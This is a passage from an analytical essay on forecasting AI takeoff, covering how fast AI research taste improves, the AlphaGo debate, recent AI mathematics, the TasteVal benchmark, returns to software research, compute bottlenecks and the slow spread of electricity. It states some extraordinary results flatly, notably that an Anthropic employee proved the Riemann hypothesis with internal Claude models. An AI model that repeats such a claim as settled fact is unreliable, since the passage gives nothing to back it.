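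The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases this slope on how quickly AIs have moved through the human range "for a variety of metrics". Eli Lifland's median estimate was 2.1 until mid-2026. If that is the slope per tenfold increase in effective compute, an AI at the level of the median researcher would reach the 98th percentile with ten times the compute and match the one-in-a-thousand researcher with about thirty times. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, going from the median to that level takes about 18 months.

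To convert skill into research progress, Lifland assumed that the one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median one. Each standard deviation of skill then multiplies that value by about 1.5, and a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies it by 2.4.

The model applies this conversion formula well beyond the range of the best humans. A critic who examined the model had no idea whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good, as the formula implies. A survey with 12 responses gave the forecasters some support for the formula within the human range, but they had none beyond it.

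Using historical data on the human range changed the takeoff forecast considerably. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, doublings of AI's speed-up of research came faster and faster, each taking about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the December 2025 model, they slow down, each taking 1.2 times as long as the one before if only taste improves, though they still sped up in 38% of the simulations. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to its new estimate of how quickly taste improves, which draws on the historical data.

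Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gives a slower slope. Its *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute adds about 1.2 SDs of skill within a profession, while also allowing three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast. At that rate, the climb from the median researcher to the one-in-a-thousand researcher takes about 31 months instead of 18. The two slopes are not quite comparable, because in Redwood's estimate part of the improvement goes to copies and speed. An AI company that put everything into quality would presumably get more than 1.2 SDs.

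The evidence behind the 1.2 varies by a factor of six:

| Comparison | SDs per factor of ten |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on five exams | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during one training run | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

The exam figure averages results that range from 0.5 SDs on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus. The Go figure was read by eye from a training curve, where AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40, while its training compute grew less than threefold. Redwood Research warns that comparing two moments in one training run can make progress look too fast, and it gives more weight to the exams and contests. The slope from Go alone would be up to four times the slope from exams, so the estimate depends largely on which metrics are used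 and how they are weighted.

In Redwood's worked example, full automation of AI research increases effective compute a millionfold within a year, starting from an AI slightly below the best human researcher. At 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per factor of ten, this adds 7.2 SDs and puts the AI six or more SDs above the best human. The best person in a profession of two million is only about five SDs above the median, so the AI would be further above the best human than the best human is above the median.

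Redwood also describes a method that doesn't use compute or exams. If AI took two years to go from the level of the median employee of an AI company to that of the best few, and research then makes five ordinary years of progress in one year, AI should improve in that year by two and a half times the gap between those levels. Forecasters can use this method only once AI has nearly crossed that gap, and they must first correct for any speed-up from AI's own help during those two years.

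### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

Go is the most commonly cited example of a sudden crossing. In a written exchange in September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it was sudden.

Christiano argued that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is an extra opening move given to the weaker player, so the number of stones measures the gap in strength. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, in 2012, which was roughly on trend. About one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. A version only one or two stones stronger could beat the best humans.

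He conceded that DeepMind's later programs were well ahead of the trend, and first estimated the lead at about six years. He then recalculated it in Elo points. The later system was 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate of 200 points a year but took about five. After allowing for hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, he settled on a lead of about ten years.

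Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress in Go. He thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he suspected that someone had searched afterwards for a measure that made it look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, which rules out hindsight. But his estimate nearly doubled when he changed the unit, so Yudkowsky was right that the choice of unit mattered.

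The larger disagreement was about why Go moved so fast at the end. Christiano said that very few people had been trying to build strong Go programs, so a well-funded company could make rapid progress just by entering the field. He expected fewer surprises in fields where thousands of people already compete to improve the same thing, and he thought deep learning was one of them. Yudkowsky compared the arrival of general AI to the Wright brothers' first flight. Their plane flew when earlier machines had not, and no one could have predicted the date by studying trends in travel. Christiano thought the equivalent of that flight had already happened with early, unimpressive neural networks, and that a long period of commercial improvement remained.

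They tried to find something to bet on but failed, partly because each thought his own view predicted the ordinary trends. Yudkowsky did claim one trend for his view, that the time from matching humans to far surpassing them has been getting shorter. The crossing times above fit this loosely, but Chinook's last four years came in the early 1990s, and the list depends on which fields one picks.

If Christiano is right about neglect, the fast part of Go's history suggests what happens when people start investing in automating a skill that few had tried to automate. AI research as a whole is far from neglected, but research taste might have been, because companies could more easily train AI to write code that passes tests than to choose experiments.

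### What AI research shares with a board game

Go has fixed rules and a winner at the end of every game, and a program can play practice games in almost no time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. AI research has each of these features to a lesser degree.

AI research most closely resembles games in how results are scored. Many experiments produce a score, such as a model's error on held-out text, and a better score usually means a better method. But a result from a small experiment may not hold at a larger scale, and researchers have no equivalent score for whether a line of research was worth starting.

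Practice takes much more computing power in research than in games. A modest research project might use 40 hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 4.9 million such projects would take 22,000 chip-years. A large AI company owns enough chips to do that, but it would have to give up much of its other work, and the most important experiments are far larger. AI can instead learn from records of other people's research. When researchers trained a small language model on pairs of ideas whose results were already known, it learned to pick the better idea 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5. That is encouraging for automating research, although such records cover only ideas that somebody thought worth trying.

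AI research also changes as the field advances. A Go opening that was good in 1990 is still roughly as good today, but a researcher's judgment about which experiments are worth running comes from experience with models that are soon out of date. If that judgment loses value as the field moves, an AI has to keep relearning it, and more often when progress is faster. None of the games in the table changes in this way, so their crossing times probably underestimate the one for AI research, other things being equal.

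### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the most recent example of fast progress, and it is closer to research than any game. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that AI could not reliably add two numbers in 2023. High-school mathematics was still a challenge in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, and by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems meant only for top experts. Earlier, in July 2025, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students.

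In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI model had resolved a problem open since 1939 and that mathematicians had verified the answer by the following morning. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI as now superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. AI went from the level of the best high-school students to beyond the best mathematicians in 16 months.

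A short crossing time can mean that skill rises steeply with effective compute, or just that effective compute grew quickly. Suppose AI matched the median research mathematician at the end of 2025 and the one-in-a-thousand mathematician eleven months later. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the slope would be about 3.4 SDs of skill per tenfold increase in effective compute. If it grew a hundredfold a year (twice as fast on a logarithmic scale), as the recent acceleration at Anthropic would suggest, the slope would be only 1.7.

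AI's ability in mathematics is also uneven, so a single position on the human scale describes it badly. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 each. No human mathematician could have done this, yet the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems.

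The main objection to using mathematics as a guide is that proofs can be checked, unlike research directions. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof that a computer had checked. A company with a reliable checker can let an AI try a hundred approaches, discard 99, and waste only the compute used for thinking. In AI research, finding out that an approach fails requires an experiment. If each experiment takes 40 chip-hours, those 99 failures use nearly 4,000 chip-hours, and a better researcher is valuable because she avoids most of them. OpenAI also chose the problems in advance, so the results are strong evidence about how well AI solves problems but weak evidence about how well it chooses them.

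Despite this objection, mathematics is a reasonable reference for the parts of AI research that end in a clear score. Finding a good proof takes many judgments about which approach to try before any checker can help, and AI evidently makes those judgments well.

### Direct tests of research taste

Forecasters have had measurements of research taste since 2026. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) of P-Zero Research tested 20 AI models on eight new research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. The same separate AI writes the code in every run, so a model cannot score well just by being a good programmer. Each run has 40 hours on a single H100 GPU.

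The researchers also hired 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI and under the same limits. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline and scored each model by how much compute it saved compared with that baseline. If the best human attempt needs 20 chip-hours to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the human experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. If the best researchers are four times as good as the median one, AI crosses that range in two doublings, which takes 28 months at the old pace and six months at the new one.

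But the acceleration depends on how one scores the runs. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored compute and compared only final results with the expert's, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason for the difference is that progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to her final result in the first 20 hours. A model that gets only that far in 40 hours has a multiplier of one half, and a model that does 5% better in the same time has a multiplier of one. Small gains in quality near the expert's level therefore count as large savings in compute, which would matter less to a company that cares about the quality of the final method.

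The problems were also easy to score, with quick feedback, by design. Tests of choosing what to work on have so far gone worse for AI:

- Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, from August 2026, asks models to judge proposals for AI safety research, using cases where experienced researchers agree. Humans scored 77% and the best model 60%.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to pick better questions.
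- Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Two of these tests could not show that an AI was better than people, even if it was. TASTE counts agreement with human judgment as correct, and *IdeaTaste* gives higher scores to proposals that resemble what people later did, so a model with excellent and unusual ideas would fail both. The political science result does not obviously have this problem, yet it shows the same split between designing a study and choosing a question.

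The AI Futures Project's forecasters saw P-Zero's early results before publication and changed their parameters modestly. Lifland raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio between the top and the median researcher from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, setting his parameters for the first time, chose a slope of 2.69 and a ratio of 4.35, partly because of those results. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his slope of 3 and his ratio of about 4.

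| Estimate | SDs per factor of ten | Median to one-in-a-thousand, at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 1.2 | 31 months |
| Lifland, before TasteVal | 2.1 | 18 months |
| Lifland, after TasteVal | 2.3 | 16 months |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 14 months |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 12 months |

Putting the TasteVal trend directly into the model has a much larger effect. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that it raises the chance of a *taste-only singularity* from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. In a taste-only singularity, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, which requires taste to improve faster than research gets harder. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the test reflects taste in real frontier research and that the three-month doubling continues.

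Lifland's smaller adjustment looks more sensible for now. The fast trend covers less than a year, appears under only one of the two scoring methods, and comes from problems that, like games, have a quick, clear score. It does have an advantage over chess and Go, because P-Zero can run the same test on next year's models to find out whether the trend has held.

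## How quickly research gets harder, and which field supplies the estimate

Better research taste can keep speeding up AI research only if taste improves faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. To estimate how fast ideas get harder to find, forecasters use past research in fields from computer chess to image recognition.

### The growth equation

Suppose that a given amount of research always improved software by the same percentage. The yearly gain in software efficiency *S* would then be research effort *R* multiplied by *S*. To allow for ideas getting harder, economists divide by *S*^β, where β measures how quickly the same effort loses its effect as software improves. This gives

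growth of *S* = *R* × *S*^(1 − β)

If β is 0, constant effort produces steady exponential growth. If β is 1, the percentage gain from a year's effort halves every time efficiency doubles.

The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy. Many versions raise *R* to a power λ, usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

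The *returns to research*, *r*, are λ divided by β. For efficiency to grow at a steady percentage rate, *R*^λ must grow as fast as *S*^β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. If λ is 1 and *r* is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes 0.7 times as long. If *r* is 0.5 instead, the next doubling takes four times as much work, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

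| *r* (with λ = 1) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Forecasters call the accelerating case a *software intelligence explosion*, because progress speeds up without any new chips. In the bottom row, even infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months in total. No program can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before then.

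### Which fields fall on each side of one

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Its best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. The paper converted these improvements into efficiency gains, counting 99 Elo points as equivalent to a doubling of computing time. It measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes.

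The 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 were enough to estimate β (0.48) and λ (0.39) separately. These give an *r* of 0.83, with each doubling taking about 6% longer than the last. Dividing Stockfish's average growth in efficiency, 55% a year, by the 23% growth in testing would have given an *r* of 2.4, which implies that each doubling takes less time than the last. That shortcut works only when both quantities grow steadily, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

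For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They began with a very wide range for *r*, from 0.03 to 38, and updated it using that average. They measured effort by counting the authors who published in each field.

Later estimates cover language models too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also put computer vision somewhat lower, at 1.26.

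| Field | Evidence on efficiency | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Productivity growth of 1.4% a year, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming research has some effect |
| Computer chess | 255 measurements, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | Doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
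| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Language models | Later estimate by Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solvers for logical conditions | Doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The estimates for the economy and chess are below 1, and those for the other fields are above it. But only language models and solvers have ranges entirely above 1, and the figure for solvers has the weakest basis, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling rather than measuring it directly. They combined Moore's law with a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

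Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess the most weight because chess has the best data. The chess estimate also measures research effort by experiments, in the form of Stockfish's tests, whereas the estimates for the other software fields count people and leave out the growth in the computing power they used. An author count, for example, therefore credits researchers with some progress they could not have made on older computers.

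Choosing which researchers to count is also hard. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months and the number of authors about every 13, so *r* is roughly 13/9, or 1.4. Counting a broader group that doubled every three years would give an *r* of 4, and counting a single fast-growing laboratory that doubled every six months would give 0.7. Erdil and colleagues did not have enough data to test which group is right. For the US economy, they could not even rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

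The output data also don't match the argument about AI researchers, which requires software that takes less compute to *run*. The vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a program needs. Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 does not apply exactly to such figures.

Tadepalli tries to correct this with data on the computing power needed to run models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Because the data cover few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines them with three estimates from training. If staff at leading AI companies double about every 9.7 months, the four imply very different values:

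| Measure of efficiency | Doubling time | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model at a fixed science score | 7 months | 1.4 |
| Training a language model to a fixed level | 8.4 months | 1.2 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed level | 9 months | 1.1 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | Nearly 8 years | 0.1 |

The combined estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The outlier comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Only the remaining factor of 2.6 would have appeared at any size.

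This is a serious problem for a forecast in which compute stays fixed, since past researchers kept getting larger computers on which new methods produced gains. Still, 0.1 is probably too low, because a company that already owns an enormous cluster can discover methods that work well at that size even if the cluster stops growing.

Tadepalli also requires AI to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, because a huge supply of AI labor doesn't help much if people still have to do an essential part of the work. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

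### From *r* to the length of takeoff

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up after AI takes over research, but not how fast progress is at the start. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then jump immediately, whether it later sped up or slowed down.

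Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the rest in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They based *r* on computer vision instead of chess and adjusted it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, they raised the estimate because better software makes AI more capable and also reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability. Davidson has also argued for lowering such estimates because researchers in an explosion could not count on ever larger computers. For example, using Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition at a fixed 2012 level of performance, with the same author count, would reduce *r* from 1.4 to about 0.8.

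Davidson and Houlden's central value for *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of *r*, which gives a probability of about 58% that *r* is above 1. They also assume that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

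They estimate a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

An example shows why the second figure is more sensitive to *r*. Suppose that software doubles in efficiency every six months, and that automation at first makes research ten times as fast, so the next doubling takes 18 days. If λ is 1 and *r* is 1.2, a millionfold gain takes five months. If *r* is 0.83, as in chess, the same gain takes more than five years. Even so, efficiency rises nearly a thousandfold in the first year, which would take about five years at the rate before automation. A chess-like *r* would therefore rule out the most extreme takeoffs, but not a very fast start.

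*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* illustrates a millionfold gain with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, in which 30,000 AIs as good as top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, become 30 million much more capable AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its specific numbers, which is reasonable given the wide range for *r*.

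### When better taste is enough

The AI Futures Project objects to measuring every improvement as additional parallel workers. Its forecasters expect a software explosion to come mainly from better research taste, so they ask whether taste alone could sustain one.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats research effort as taste multiplied by the rate at which the company gets through experiments. If that rate and training compute stay fixed, and taste doubles *m* times whenever software efficiency (*S*) doubles, then research effort grows as *S*^*m*, while ideas get harder to find as *S*^β. In a comment on the paper, Thomas Kwa gives the condition for a taste-only singularity as *m* > β.

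Each doubling of taste then takes 2^(β/*m* − 1) times as long as the last. The forecasters' published calculation for their median case in December 2025 fits this formula with β at 0.315 and *m* at 0.248, so each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's parameters, 38% of simulations met the condition, and a little under half of those (17% of the total) accelerated at least as strongly as the *AI 2027* takeoff model.

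Small changes in *m* can reverse the median result. With *m* at 0.248, a tenfold gain in efficiency improves taste 1.8-fold. If Lifland's slope is read as the gain per factor of ten, taste would improve 2.4-fold instead, *m* would be 0.38, and the doublings would get faster. The forecasters took their slope from AI's past crossings of the human range, so that choice of reference domain can determine whether their model produces an explosion.

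The AI Futures Project's β is also on the optimistic side. With λ at 1, it would correspond to an *r* of about 3, higher than any estimate in the table of fields except the one for solvers. This figure is not strictly comparable with those in the table, because the AI Futures Project counts experiment compute as part of research effort, but the forecasters themselves call their estimate fairly aggressive. However, a simulation can reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity, since the full model lets the company's compute keep growing.

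### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop it

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. A company with a million AI researchers but no additional chips could produce far more ideas than it could test. Most estimates of *r* come from periods when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so they do not show what extra researchers would achieve without more computing power.

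Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the problem in terms of the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily a company can replace compute with research labor, or the reverse. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for scarce compute, and an explosion requires only that *r* exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labor's share of research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually limits research effort however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

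They estimated σ from how AI companies' purchases changed as chips got cheaper relative to researchers. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research compute directly, σ was 2.58, so compute and labor looked like good substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor cannot replace experiments at all.

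The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys a hundred times as much per researcher. That strong response to the price gives a σ of 2. But if the company's largest models also need a hundred times as much compute, each full-sized experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the company runs as many per researcher as before. The number of experiments hasn't changed with their price, so σ is 0.

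The second measure seems closer to what researchers need, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. But its data are much worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

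The assumed share also looks doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. If the assumed share were wrong by the same proportion every year, σ would not be affected, but it would be if the true share changed over time.

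This 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute to find out how much each contributes. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Even if σ is below 1, the maximum speed-up might be large. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula equivalent to a σ of 0.83, in which unlimited AI labor would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With equal weights on labor and compute, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which falls to 4 if σ is 0.67 and to 2 if σ is 0.5. The AI Futures Project's 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labor ran from 2 to 201, a range that includes both a minor improvement and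 a complete transformation of research.

Better research taste partly offsets the limit, because a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips, though they still need to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu leave this out by treating all labor as equal in quality. The AI Futures Project includes it, which is why its model can produce an explosion even though it treats labor and experiment compute as complements.

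The objection also changes how to read estimates of *r*. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill use figures in which research compute grows 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. Counting staff alone gives an *r* of 1.3. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight lowers it to about 1, because total inputs have grown faster than staff. If compute then stops growing, better software raises only the labor input, which has one-third of the weight, so the effective return falls to about 0.3. On this calculation, *r* would have to exceed 3 for an explosion.

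That result assumes a σ of exactly 1 and a particular weight for compute, so it is not decisive. But it is a better starting point than an author count that ignores compute. Anyone who uses the computer vision figure should at least explain why experiments would not reduce it.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop more directly. They set the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency, staff and experiment chips have all roughly tripled each year. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more software efficiency, so for progress to sustain itself, each point must make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since companies introduced coding agents, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

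This conclusion also depends on which estimate of software progress they use. They list another that includes improvements after initial training, with efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. But inputs may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders cannot tell how much this lowers the return without knowing what the company spends on AI labor, people and experiments.

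## The slow spread of earlier technologies as a guide

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their essay, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses *diffusion* as its reference domain, meaning the spread of a technology into use by people, firms and institutions. They base their forecast on slower changes, such as those in how hospitals treat patients, which could not happen as quickly as OpenAI has expanded its use of coding agents.

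"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so it does not predict small effects. The paper presents its forecast as a median outcome and gives no probabilities.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and adoption is when people decide to use a product. Organisations, laws and habits then have to change before the product makes much difference. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses it (innovation), and law firms taking up the tool in large numbers (diffusion).

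Some stages take longer than others, and the slow ones account for most of the total time. Suppose a method takes one year to invent, two to become a product and ten to reach most firms, and that those firms need another fifteen to reorganise around it. The whole process takes 28 years. An AI that invented the method instantly would shorten the process by only one year, to 27.

Adoption is slow because people need time to learn a tool, and firms need longer to change their procedures and responsibilities. Safety concerns add to the delay. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, quotes the essay's example of a sepsis prediction tool made by the medical software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

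Even an AI that does the work well may not change the job. In conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan adds that no identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI seems to explain this.

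The argument so far is compatible with AI becoming superhuman in a laboratory while most workplaces stay the same. To predict slow progress in AI itself, Narayanan and Kapoor need a further premise, that invention depends on adoption because developers learn from real use what to fix. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after about three hours of practice against itself, but Waymo's self-driving cars, in development for some twenty years, had to improve through trials on real roads. If most valuable skills are more like driving than chess, developers have to wait for each version to reach users before they can improve on it.

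### How electricity changed factories

The economic historian Paul David presented "The Dynamo and the Computer" to the American Economic Association in 1990, hoping to persuade economists that they could learn about computers from the history of electricity. Slate's *the shock of the new* (2007) recounts that people could buy light bulbs by 1879 and that New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

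Electricity supplied just over 50% of the power in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Electricity therefore reached half of factory power 38 years after the first generating stations. A symmetrical S-curve through the 1919 and 1929 figures takes about 32 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

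Factory design was the main reason for the delay. A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, which turned shafts and belts that drove every machine at the same speed, so owners stacked several floors around it. At first, many owners just added electric motors to this arrangement. In the *group drive* system, each motor turned a section of shafting that drove several machines, so the factory kept its belts and layout.

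The larger gains came from *unit drive*, in which each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so they could have lighter walls and a single storey, and owners could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. But an owner whose steam plant still worked would usually have lost money by replacing it. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that electricity gave workers more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they recruited, trained and paid them.

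Cheaper power and higher wages also led factory owners to switch to electricity sooner. Regional utilities began selling power at much lower prices after about 1914 to 1917. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Firms were also investing heavily in new plants, which they could design for electricity from the start.

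The gains then came quickly. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital had grown by less than 1% a year, or at most 35% in total. In the 1920s alone it rose by 76%, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Electricity is therefore a precedent for a long delay followed by rapid change, and a forecast that extended the 1890–1919 trend would have missed the change.

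David and Wright attribute the surge to developments in electric power and the labor market that were largely independent and happened to coincide. A forecaster who uses electricity's forty years as a guide therefore also includes the effects of a world war and an immigration law. The forecaster must also choose a starting point. A 38-year lag ends in 2060 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but in 2050 if counted from AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012.

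Other technologies support the general pattern of delay. IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, more than sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much. But the class of *general purpose technologies*, to which steam belongs, has vague boundaries. Economists have also included waterwheels, railways, lasers and the internet, and David and Wright worry that the concept is being applied too widely, since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

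### Which causes of delay AI shares

AI users do not have to wait for a power grid to be built, as early users of electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. In the 1990s, by contrast, people spent years waiting for computers to get cheaper and learning to use them at work or at a friend's house before they adopted the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think that removing this wait has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but that it feels dramatically faster because everyone must now decide immediately whether to use each new tool.

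The cost of scrapping old equipment also looks smaller, because an office can usually run AI on the computers it already owns. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas firms had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. The comparison with electricity is weakest here, because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could plan its own introduction and do much of the work involved.

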